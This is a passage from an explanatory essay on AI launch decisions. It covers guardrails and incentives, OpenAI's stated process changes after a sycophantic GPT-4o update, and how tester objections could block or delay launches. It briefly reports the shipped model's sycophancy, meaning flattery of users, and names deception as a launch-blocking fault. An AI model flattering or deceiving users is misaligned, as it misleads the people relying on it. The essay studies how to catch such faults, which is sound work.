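Guardrails affect selection by ruling out the worst options, and they keep the protected aim on people's screens. They don't change rewards, so an employee whose bonus depends on revenue still has a reason to use up the full 0.5%. They can also create a new confusion if people start to treat the limit as the aim, as when a mapmaker assumes that Black voters can elect their candidate at 50.2% but not at 48%. A guardrail also requires a measurement. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so a guardrail couldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update.

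### Letting an objection stop a launch

In that case, the only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, and the company launched the model anyway. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said it would change several parts of the process:

- It would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block one.
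- It would block launches on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
- It would give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and improve its other tests.
- It would sometimes let users who opt in try a model early and give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

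The second promise matters most here because it lets an aim affect the decision before anyone has found a way to measure it. Most of the others add measurements or information, which would probably catch another flatterer but may not help with a fault nobody has thought of yet.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the first promise, but it doesn't show whether the company keeps the second, because the model did badly on tests. Evidence of that would be OpenAI stopping a launch because a few testers were uneasy, even though the test results looked good.

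Such a rule may help even if people rarely use it. A written policy could give a cautious manager some protection from blame for holding back a model with excellent scores, much as the official recommendation did for Kentucky's judges. But it doesn't remove whatever reward the manager gets for launching on time.

The rule can also hold back many good updates if, as in the earlier example, testers object to three for every bad one. If an objection only delays the launch for a week while someone investigates, the company loses four weeks for each bad update it catches, which is worth it if that update would do more harm than the delays. During the week, the team can try to find out what is bothering the testers and write a test for it, much as Ng would change the metric after seeing the pornographic pictures. If the team finds nothing by the end of the week, someone still has to decide how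 much weight to give the testers' unease.

That would be easier with a record of how often the testers had been right. Before each launch, they could write down how likely they think it is that the company will have to withdraw the update. After fifty launches, the company could compare their forecasts with what happened, as Grove and colleagues did with clinicians. It would need to launch some of the updates they objected to, because it can't learn whether an objection was right if nobody uses the update.
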